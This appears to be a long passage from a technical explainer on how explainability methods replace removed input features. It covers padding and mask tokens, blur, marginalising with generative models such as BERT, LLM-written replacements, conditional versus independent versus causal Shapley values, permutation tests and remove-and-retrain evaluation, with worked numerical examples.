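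A blank keeps the other features in place, but it is still an input. A grey pixel, for example, is still a colour. With text, researchers often use zeros or a padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, but replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the padding token, not the loss of the comma.

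A mask token is not a neutral replacement if the classifier was trained for its task without one, and many language models have no mask token.

A researcher with access to the inside of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can block attention instead. Attention is the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. Excluding one token from this step in every layer has the same effect as deleting it, except that later tokens keep their original positions. The remaining words still form a broken sentence. If the researcher blocks only the path from the removed token to the answer, its information can still reach the answer through other tokens that have taken it in.

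### Blur, noise and borrowed values

Blurring part of an image often leaves much of the evidence in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used four methods to fill in the bird's outline in each of 1,000 photographs and measured how often a classifier still chose the right class.

| What fills the bird's outline | Correct classifications |
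|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| A blurred version of it | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Background painted by a generative model | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Even when entire photographs were blurred, the classifier being explained gave the right class an average probability of 0.32. But a lower figure in the table isn't necessarily better, because noise may have disrupted the classifier as well as hidden the bird.

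The removed input can be replaced with a value from another example, which is at least realistic by itself. In a table, this can be another person's entry in the same column, and in an image, a patch from the same position in another photograph. This is independent replacement. The new value may not fit its surroundings. For example, a patch of sea may appear in the middle of a dog's face. Averaging over many such values makes the result depend less on any one of them, but doesn't make them fit.

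### Marginalising

Someone who reads a review with one word covered can still guess its sentiment by considering which words are likely in the gap. Marginalising applies this idea to a model. It averages the model's output over the possible values of the removed feature, weighted by their probability given everything else:

p(*y* | *x* without *i*) = Σ p(*v* | *x* without *i*) · p(*y* | *x* with *i* = *v*)

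Here *y* is the class to be explained, and the sum runs over every value *v* that feature *i* could take. The first factor comes from a *generator*, a separate model that estimates how likely each value is. The second comes from running the tested model with *v* in place of the removed value. The equation is exact in probability theory, but here the two factors come from different models, so the result is approximate.

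The procedure for one feature is:

1. Hide the feature and use the generator to estimate the probability of each replacement.
2. Draw a random sample of replacements, or list all those above some minimum probability.
3. Run the tested model once with each replacement in the gap.
4. Average the probabilities it gives to *y*. Listed replacements need weighting by their probability, but random draws don't, because likely values already come up more often.
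5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

With *p* for the original probability of *y* and *q* for the average, the last step is

effect = log₂[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log₂[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

An effect of 1 means that the feature doubled the odds of *y*.

Take the review "a slow but wonderful film", which the invented classifier scored at 0.90, and hide "wonderful". Suppose the generator finds four candidates.

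| Word in the gap | Generator's probability | Classifier's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| short | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The marginalised score is 0.70. The odds of "positive" fall from 9:1 to 7:3, so the effect is 3.17 − 1.22 = 1.95. The next table compares marginalising with deletion, which gave a score of 0.30 earlier, and with a mask token, for which we assume a score of 0.45.

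| Replacement rule | Score without "wonderful" | Effect in probability | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.39 |
| Mask token | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.46 |
| Marginalising | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.95 |

Marginalising gives the smallest effect because a compliment usually follows "slow but", so the likely replacements are mostly positive too. It measures how much more positive the review is with "wonderful" than with those replacements. The mask token's larger effect combines the loss of the word with the classifier's reaction to an unfamiliar token.

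Random sampling adds some error. In this example, the average of ten draws would typically differ from 0.70 by about 0.09, nearly half of the 0.20 effect. With 100 draws, the typical error would be about 0.03.

### From tables to images and text

According to Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues' *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways to treat a feature as unknown in 2008. They could label it as unknown, which few classifiers allow, retrain the classifier without it, or marginalise, which means averaging the classifier's predictions over the feature's possible values. When marginalising, they used the feature's overall distribution because its distribution given many other features is hard to estimate.

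Zintgraf and colleagues considered this too crude for images, where a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. They replaced each patch of 10×10 pixels with contents predicted from the surrounding pixels in a 14×14 patch. The predictions came from a multivariate normal distribution, which captures averages and correlations between pixels but not more complex patterns. They drew ten samples per patch, moved the patch across the image and gave each pixel the average score of all the patches that covered it. In their examples, the maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with patches from other photographs.

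A 224×224-pixel image has over 46,000 positions for such a patch, so ten samples at each would take more than 460,000 runs. On the hardware of the time, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the classifier.

The normal distribution also produced patches that looked unlike real photographs. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a picture of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. The classifier had given "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird lowered this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so by this measure the background mattered slightly more than the bird. Yi and colleagues then trained a neural network to generate each patch of 8×8 pixels from the surrounding 24×24. With these patches, replacing the background hardly changed the prediction.

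For text, Kim and colleagues used BERT, a model trained to guess hidden words, to estimate how likely each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary was to appear in place of the removed one. They ignored tokens with a probability below 1 in 100,000, which barely changed the scores and left an average of 791 candidates per position. A sentence of 20 tokens still needs almost 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for plain leave-one-out.

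Words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalising and 0.175 with replacement by zeros, as one would expect if the zeros themselves disturbed the classifier. Kim and colleagues also reported that marginalising identified important words more accurately, but they checked this by replacing words with BERT's suggestions. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) showed that this check is biased towards marginalising with BERT, and found no evidence that the method beats plain deletion.

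Harbecke and Alt independently proposed much the same method and drew 100 replacements per word from BERT. One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deleting "forced" has little effect on the classifier, but replacing it often has a larger effect.

| Word in place of "forced" | Times drawn | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
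| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.0001 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |

"Forced" gets a high score under marginalising because several likely alternatives are compliments that reverse the prediction. The review would be negative even with no word there, so the score reflects the effects of "warm" and "beautiful" as well as that of "forced". Harbecke and Alt also propose reporting the standard deviation of the outputs, which shows how much the prediction depends on that position, whatever word is there.

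### Painting over parts of an image

Generative models that fill holes in photographs can replace much larger regions than the patches above. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest part of an image that preserves the classifier's prediction when the rest is replaced. They compared three simple fillers (the average colour, blur and random colours) with three that took the kept part of the image into account.

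One of Chang and colleagues' tests cropped the picture to the region found, enlarged it and ran the classifier again. The score is lower, which is better, when the region is small and the classifier still recognises it. The most advanced generator scored −0.02, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the simple fillers. But when they used the regions to locate the object in the picture, the error rate was 57% for that generator, 51% to 53% for the simple fillers, and only 47% for always guessing a box in the centre. They argue that location is a poor test because a classifier may need only a small part of an object. They also acknowledge that the generator limits the quality of the explanations.

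Agarwal and Nguyen found that the generator could paint a plausible background over a bird, but when given only the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background it had to fill in. Chang and colleagues' method required this second task, which the generator had not been trained to do.

Agarwal and Nguyen therefore had the same generator fill in what the explanation method removed. With LIME's usual grey filler, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the altered images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With infilling, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a patch across photographs and measured its effect where it lay outside the object. A grey patch changed the probability of the right class by an average of 0.09, and an infilled one by 0.04. The gains in locating objects were smaller, with LIME's error rate falling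 from 28.1% to 26.6% and that of occlusion from 41.9% to 39.0%.

Marginalising requires averaging over the possible replacements, so a single infilled image is not enough. Yi and colleagues make this point about Chang and colleagues' generator, which always fills a given gap with the same content. In the film review, using only the likeliest word, "enjoyable", would give a score of 0.85 and an effect of 0.05, while averaging over all four candidates gives an effect of 0.20.

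### When the replacement restores the evidence

In the worked example, the generator put "wonderful" back 30% of the time. The original word contributes nothing to the difference, so the effect in probability is

(1 − probability of the original word) × (original score − average score with the other words)

The other three words have an average score of 0.43 / 0.70 = 0.614, so the effect is 0.70 × (0.90 − 0.614) = 0.20. If the generator had been certain of "wonderful", the effect would have been zero for any classifier.

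Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in pairs of sentences and 65% in longer passages with questions. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the measured effect on the classifier's probability can't exceed 0.19, however much the classifier relies on that word. The limit is much looser in log-odds when the classifier is confident, since a fall from 0.9999 to 0.81 is a change of about 11 in base 2.

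In one example from Pham and colleagues, a classifier had to decide whether "A group of people prepare cars for racing" contradicts "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT predicted "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963, because any two of these words make the third easy to predict. All three words got scores close to zero. The scores stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer, which they did three times. The low scores therefore came from BERT's predictions and not from anything the classifier had learned.

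Excluding the original word from the candidates doesn't solve this. After "hot", BERT's most probable candidate was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, so only implausible replacements would be left. Removing the whole phrase might work better, because a phrase is harder to predict from the remaining words. Kim and colleagues' method allows this by sampling one word given the context, then the next given the context and the first word. Pham and colleagues likewise suspect that marginalising is more useful for phrases than for single words.

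A researcher may also want predictable features to get low scores. Zintgraf and colleagues regard easily predicted pixels as redundant and want them to count for less, although a classifier may still use them.

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, want replacements that look realistic but resemble the original as little as possible. They use *knockoffs*, artificial variables from statistics that have the same correlations with one another as the real ones. Swapping a real variable for its knockoff leaves the overall distribution unchanged, and the knockoff adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables contain. They tested knockoffs only on handwritten digits, and one of their two generators overfitted. Knockoffs also can't fully solve the problem, since a replacement for "air" between "hot" and "balloons" can't be both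 natural and very different from "air".

### How the generator affects the score

The score also depends on what the generator learned from its own training data. Kim and colleagues used the standard BERT as the generator to explain a film review classifier, and the words "film" and "movie" got scores of 0.256 and 0.631, although neither expresses an opinion. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores for the same classifier fell to 0.007 and 0.321. The retrained BERT had presumably learned to expect "film" in a film review.

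Kim and colleagues expect explanations to improve as language models do. That seems right for "film", but a better language model also restores important words more often, which lowers their scores. Pham and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would produce unfaithful scores for this reason.

When the tested model is itself a language model, it can serve as its own generator. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score each token of a prompt. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability given the full prompt, divided by its probability with that token marginalised out. These models predict a token only from the text before it, while marginalising also has to take account of the text after it. Shilpika and colleagues solve this with Bayes' rule:

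p(*v* | text before and after) ∝ p(*v* | text before) × p(text after | text before, *v*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all tokens turns the products into probabilities.

A negative score means that the response would be more likely on average with other tokens in that position. In one test, a prompt introduced a text with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled response that included the right year. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and a piece of the word "Sentence" was a more likely token in that position. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently. The score helped identify an edit that improved the response, but this is a single case from a study of seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

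This method doesn't use a second model that could bias the scores, but predictable tokens still tend to score close to zero. It also sums over the whole vocabulary, which requires tens of thousands of evaluations for every token in the prompt.

### Replacements written on instruction

Large language models can also write replacements that follow instructions. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's basic procedure but fills the gaps instead of leaving them empty. For each text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 versions in a single call. Each version has its own list of words to keep unchanged and gaps to fill. The new words should preserve the classifier's label in half of the versions and reverse it in the other half.

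An earlier method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the whole text. Mihaila and colleagues object that this changes vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the output. LIME-LLM avoids this problem by keeping some words fixed. Its instructions also forbid replacing important words with synonyms in the versions meant to reverse the label. Otherwise, a language model might replace "terrible" with "poor", which still supports the original label.

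Fluent replacements often leave the classifier's output unchanged. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods of editing a text just enough to change a BERT classifier's label. The methods that used large language models produced the most natural text but often failed to change the label.

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts in which people had marked the words they considered important. The figures below are the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance.

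| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%, but in the two largest cases LIME scored well below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 for hate speech and 0.745 for ungrammatical sentences, both better than LIME-LLM. LIME's scores therefore did contain information about which words people had marked, and its low results may be due to the sign of the scores as well as to broken text. Agreement with people's markings also doesn't show that the classifier used the marked words.

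The instructions given to the language model may distort the scores. LIME-LLM prompts a language model for words that push the prediction in a chosen direction instead of words that are likely in the gap, so it doesn't marginalise. If the language model can reverse a review's meaning by filling a gap, the removed word can seem important even if it contributed little to the original prediction.

The choice of language model also matters. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech texts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

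## Should the replacement fit the inputs that remain?

Suppose a bank's analyst wants to remove the age from a retired 70-year-old's loan application. Drawing a new age from all applicants could produce a retired 25-year-old, because this method, called *independent replacement*, ignores the features that remain. *Conditional replacement* takes those features into account, for example by drawing only from retired applicants. The new age might then be 68 or 74, which is realistic but close to the original. Marginalising with a language model such as BERT is a form of conditional replacement.

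Let *x_S* be the values the analyst keeps and *X_rest* the features they remove. Both rules average the model's output *f*(*x_S*, *X_rest*) over possible values of the removed features, but with different weights:

- Independent replacement weights them by P(*x_rest*), their frequency in the whole dataset.
- Conditional replacement weights them by P(*x_rest* | *x_S*), their frequency among cases that share the kept values.

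The rules agree if the kept and removed features are unrelated.

When an analyst removes several features, independent replacement can copy all the missing values from one other record or draw each from a different record. Separate draws break more of the correlations between features and produce less realistic records. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated the version of the Shapley value that uses separate draws the clearest, perhaps because its logic is simple, though clarity doesn't make its scores more accurate.

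### A feature and its copy

Janzing and colleagues show how far apart the two rules can be with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

*x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half, so they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the model's average output depends on which features the analyst keeps.

| Features kept | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
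|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only when the analyst keeps *x*₂ alone. Under conditional replacement, *x*₂ = 1 implies *x*₁ = 1, so the output is 1. Under independent replacement, *x*₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 1/2.

The Shapley value of *x*₂ averages what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. With conditional replacement, this is

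½ × [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4

With independent replacement, it is

½ × [(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Conditional replacement therefore gives a score of 1/4 to a feature that the model never uses. This is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a feature scores zero if it never adds anything, because the axiom applies to the averages in the table, not to the model itself. Keeping *x*₂ raises the conditional average from 1/2 to 1, because it reveals *x*₁.

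Conditional replacement has a different problem in leave-one-out tests. If the analyst removes *x*₁ and keeps *x*₂ = 1, conditional replacement always restores *x*₁ = 1. The output doesn't change, so the only feature the model uses gets a measured effect of 0. Independent replacement sets *x*₁ to 0 half of the time, which lowers the average output to 1/2 and correctly shows that *x*₁ matters.

| Score | Conditional: *x*₁ | Conditional: *x*₂ | Independent: *x*₁ | Independent: *x*₂ |
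|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

However, independent replacement gets this result only by running the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. If inputs must stay realistic, removing *x*₁ alone cannot show that it has an effect here, because *x*₁ has only one realistic value when *x*₂ = 1.

### The case for independent replacement

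Janzing and colleagues think the 1/4 is a mistake, because setting one of a program's inputs doesn't change the others. SHAP's original theory called for conditional replacement, but its software used independent replacement as an approximation because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the theory should have called for independent replacement too, and they wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by switching the software to conditional replacement.

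They also compared the two rules on linear models, including some trained on smartphone motion data. They defined a feature's correct score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Independent replacement came closer to these scores, especially for features with a weight of zero. But as in the loan test by Chen and colleagues, using a linear model gave independent replacement an advantage from the start, so anyone who rejects that definition of influence has no reason to be persuaded by the experiment.

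### The case for conditional replacement

Covert and colleagues ask instead what the model would predict if it knew only some of the features. Suppose *f* gives the probability of a disease, and we know only that a patient has *x*₂ = 1. By the rules of probability, the patient's risk is the average of *f* over all patients with *x*₂ = 1. In the example above, that average is 1. Independent replacement gives 1/2, which would be correct only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ were unrelated.

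Covert and colleagues prove that conditional replacement is the only way to extend a model to missing features that is consistent with both the rules of probability and the data. Filling gaps with a fixed default is also consistent with those rules, but only for an imaginary dataset in which every feature always has its default value.

If the model is as accurate as the data allow, conditional replacement also measures how much information each feature carries about the outcome. Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's scores under conditional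 replacement, but not with its scores under independent replacement.

Independent replacement can also make a useful feature look harmful. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether abalone, a shellfish, were older than the median from closely related measurements of length and weight. They averaged each feature's Shapley values over the data so that the scores added up to the part of the model's accuracy that the features explain. One feature had a large negative score with independent replacement, as if the model would do better without it. The replacement had combined one animal's length with another's weight, producing abalone unlike any in the data.

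Replacing features can create inputs that are meaningless, not just unlikely. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) studies programs that choose actions based on the state of their surroundings. Mixing features from different states can produce a state that cannot exist, such as a chess position with two white kings. The paper uses conditional replacement on the grounds that the program's response to such a state can't be interpreted. It also gives little weight to the argument about unused features, because most trained models use every available feature at least slightly.

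These arguments show that conditional replacement is the right way to predict from partial information, but someone examining a program may want to know something else. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that conditional replacement can make features the model doesn't use look important, and that other rules may be better for studying how a model computes its predictions.

### Shuffling a column forces a model to extrapolate

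The permutation test shuffles one column of a table, so the replacement values are independent of the other columns. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling a pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate to cases absent from its training data, and its errors on them contribute to the importance score.

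They demonstrated this with an outcome that depended on *x*₁ and a little noise, but not on *x*₂. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the training examples lay in a diagonal band, from low values of both to high values of both. Shuffling *x*₂ scattered the test points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training examples.

A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. A box that reaches into an empty corner gets its examples from the band, whose *x*₁ may be much higher or lower than the test point's. Changing *x*₂ can therefore move a point into a different box and change the prediction. Random forests, which average many such trees, gave *x*₂ importance even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one training run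 to another.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For both random forests and neural networks, the permutation test ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. For linear regression, the ranking followed the true weights. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently outside the data.

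But the test is accurate about the forest, whose output in the empty corners does depend on *x*₂, even though the outcome does not. Hooker and Mentch count this result as an error because they compare the scores with the process that generated the data. An engineer who wants to know how the forest will treat unusual cases might find it useful.

Their alternatives include drawing the shuffled values conditionally and training a new model without the feature. In their simulations, these methods gave similar rankings and lowered the scores of correlated features. A formula for linear models shows why. If a feature has weight β, the average increase in squared error is

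- 2β² × Var(*X*) when shuffling freely
- 2β² × Var(*X* | the other features) when replacing conditionally

Here Var(*X*) is the variance of the feature, and the conditional variance is the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the full variance. Conditional replacement therefore lowers the score by 81%, although the model's weight hasn't changed. If one feature is an exact copy of the other, the conditional variance and the score are both zero.

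*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated Hooker and Mentch's larger test. Free shuffling again gave the correlated pair the wrong scores. Restricted shuffling and artificial knockoff features both gave scores close to the study's reference values, although the results for random forests varied more.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. Independent replacement is "true to the model" because it credits only the features the model uses, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information.

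One of their examples is the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). Every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and *x*₁ is unrelated to both, the scores are as follows.

| Feature | Independent: Shapley value and leave-one-out effect | Conditional: Shapley value | Conditional: leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
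| *x*₂ | 2 | 2.45 | 0.2 |
| *x*₃ | 3 | 2.55 | 0.3 |

Independent replacement recovers the weights. The conditional Shapley values for *x*₂ and *x*₃ are almost equal because each feature nearly determines the other. Their conditional leave-one-out effects are small because the remaining feature supplies most of the information in the removed one.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Independent replacement gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave it some importance and lowered the scores of the other features, because BMI is correlated with them.

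Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. If BMI were a protected characteristic such as gender, an auditor could use its score as a sign that other inputs were standing in for it. Chen and colleagues admit that a simple correlation check could also find such stand-ins. The score doesn't show that the model uses BMI.

In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Hugh Chen and colleagues recommend independent replacement when a bank explains why it refused a loan, because applicants need to know which entries the bank's model responds to. They recommend conditional replacement for scientific discovery, and tested it with real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. Then they fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore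 the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent scores. When the lasso picked a gene that was only correlated with a causal one, conditional replacement could still give the causal gene some credit.

A biologist can also get this benefit by changing the model. Chen and colleagues found that an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, shared some of the credit among them even with independent replacement. With either approach, a gene that is merely correlated with a cause also gets credit, so the ranking suggests which genes to test but doesn't establish that they affect the response.

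Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, object to the loan example, in which Chen and colleagues imagined applicants setting one feature at a time to its average. Real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others. Someone who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their employment record and their debts.

This is a good objection to using the scores as advice, but conditional replacement doesn't solve the problem. Applicants with high incomes may tend to have large mortgages, but a pay rise doesn't by itself increase an applicant's mortgage. To predict what would happen to an applicant who changed one feature, the bank needs to know how the features affect each other.

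### Adding the causes in the world

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third rule that uses this knowledge. The rule treats a kept feature as if someone had intervened in the real world to set its value, and lets the other features respond. If season affects temperature, setting the season changes the likely temperatures, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, change only the program's inputs.

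The scores now depend on a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. The table shows the rule applied to the model *f* = *x*₁ and the input (1, 1).

| Relation in the world | Shapley value: *x*₁ / *x*₂ | Leave-one-out effect: *x*₁ / *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ causes *x*₂ | 1/2 / 0 | 1/2 / 0 |
| *x*₂ causes *x*₁ | 1/4 / 1/4 | 0 / 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 1/2 / 0 | 1/2 / 0 |

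If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, changing *x*₂ in the world also changes *x*₁, which changes the output. Heskes and colleagues call this an *indirect effect*. A feature has a *direct effect* through its own input to the model. Independent replacement measures only direct effects. Conditional replacement gives *x*₂ a Shapley value of 1/4 in all three rows, even where changing *x*₂ would not change *x*₁.

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days with a temperature of about 13°C. Independent replacement explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores reflected this by dividing credit between season and temperature differently on the two days.

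They argue that people naturally explain events by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances. That seems plausible for weather and bikes, but they didn't test it on users, and they call for studies that do. Causal scores, like conditional ones, can give credit to an input that the program ignores, which is a drawback for someone auditing the program.

The main difficulty with the method is knowing the graph. In the table, the data are identical in all three rows, so we can't tell from them which row is correct. Heskes and colleagues reduce the knowledge required by asking for a rough causal order instead of the full graph. For the bikes, they put the long-term trend first, then season, then weather. The user also has to say whether related features at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause.

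A Shapley variant that gives more credit to earlier causes is especially sensitive to these choices. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that *x*₁ comes before *x*₂, the variant gives *x*₁ a score of 0 and *x*₂ a score of 1/2, even though *x*₁ has no effect on *x*₂.

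Researchers have since built other methods on causal graphs. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes several, including one that scores the graph's arrows instead of the features.

### Which question does each rule answer?

Researchers increasingly see the rules as suited to different questions. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between forcing a feature to a baseline value, which suits debugging, and observing its value, which suits measuring how well the feature predicts. They ask researchers to name the version of the Shapley value they compute, because charts of different versions look the same.

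Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest that researchers begin by stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. One of their examples is the model ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂, where *x*₂ is again a copy of *x*₁. The model uses *x*₁, because its output is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0). Each feature is relevant to the model's calculation but irrelevant to anyone who already knows the other, because it gives them no new information.

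They also simulated data with three pairs of near-copies and 12 columns of noise. Shuffling a column gave high scores to both members of each pair. Dropping a column and training a new model gave all six paired columns scores so low that they were hard to distinguish from noise. Both results are reasonable, because a model can depend on a column even when a new model trained without it would perform about as well.

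An input's measured influence depends on the choice of score as well as the replacement rule. Suppose *x*₁ affects *x*₂, *x*₂ affects *x*₃, and only *x*₃ directly affects the outcome. Once *x*₃ is known, *x*₁ adds no information about the outcome, so an accurate model's conditional leave-one-out effect for *x*₁ is zero. The conditional Shapley value of *x*₁ is generally not zero, because it also counts what *x*₁ adds when *x*₃ is missing.

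| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does the program respond to this entry? | Independent replacement |
| Does this entry add information that the others lack? | Conditional replacement with leave-one-out |
| Does this entry carry useful information, even if others repeat it? | Conditional replacement with Shapley values |
| How would the prediction change if someone changed this feature in the world? | Causal replacement, with a correct causal graph |

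For the moving company accused of discrimination, the first question is whether its program responds to the gender entry, and answering it calls for independent replacement. A regulator concerned about other entries standing in for gender would also want conditional Shapley values. In either case, a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature can raise the output in some subsets and lower it in others, and these effects can average to zero.

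## Can the model be adapted to missing inputs?

Every replacement rule has drawbacks, so some researchers keep the grey squares and blanks and change the model instead. They retrain it on inputs with parts removed, redesign it to skip the missing parts, or correct its outputs.

### Remove and retrain

Grey patches are no longer strange to a network that has learned from photographs containing them. Hooker and colleagues used this idea to build ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of attribution methods:

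1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for shares between 10% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered set of training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.

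A better attribution method should make accuracy fall further. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels in two ways that don't depend on the network: at random and with an edge filter.

They tested three common methods based on gradients, which measure how much the network's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. On all three image datasets, networks retrained without the pixels these methods ranked highest were more accurate than networks retrained without random pixels. The methods also did no better than the edge filter. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work.

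Two variants did far better than random removal. Both add noise to the image 15 times and combine the resulting scores, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance. The study took a lot of computation because it required training five networks on each of 540 altered versions of the datasets.

### What a retrained network can pick up

ROAR's results depend on the information left in the altered images, whether or not the original network used it. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces and ignores their paws. An accurate attribution method marks the faces as important, so they are removed. A new network can then learn to recognise dogs by their paws, so accuracy barely falls and the method scores poorly despite being accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, which is one reason they test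 several levels of removal.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, describe another distortion caused by the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so it leaves pixels with negative scores, which can also be informative. For example, a patch of fur might raise a network's logit for "dog" by 1 and for "cat" by 2, and leave "car" unchanged. If the three logits were equal before, the probability of "dog" falls from 33% to 24%. The fur therefore gets a negative score for "dog", although it is good evidence that the picture shows a dog rather than a car. ROAR leaves the fur in the picture, and a new network can learn from it.

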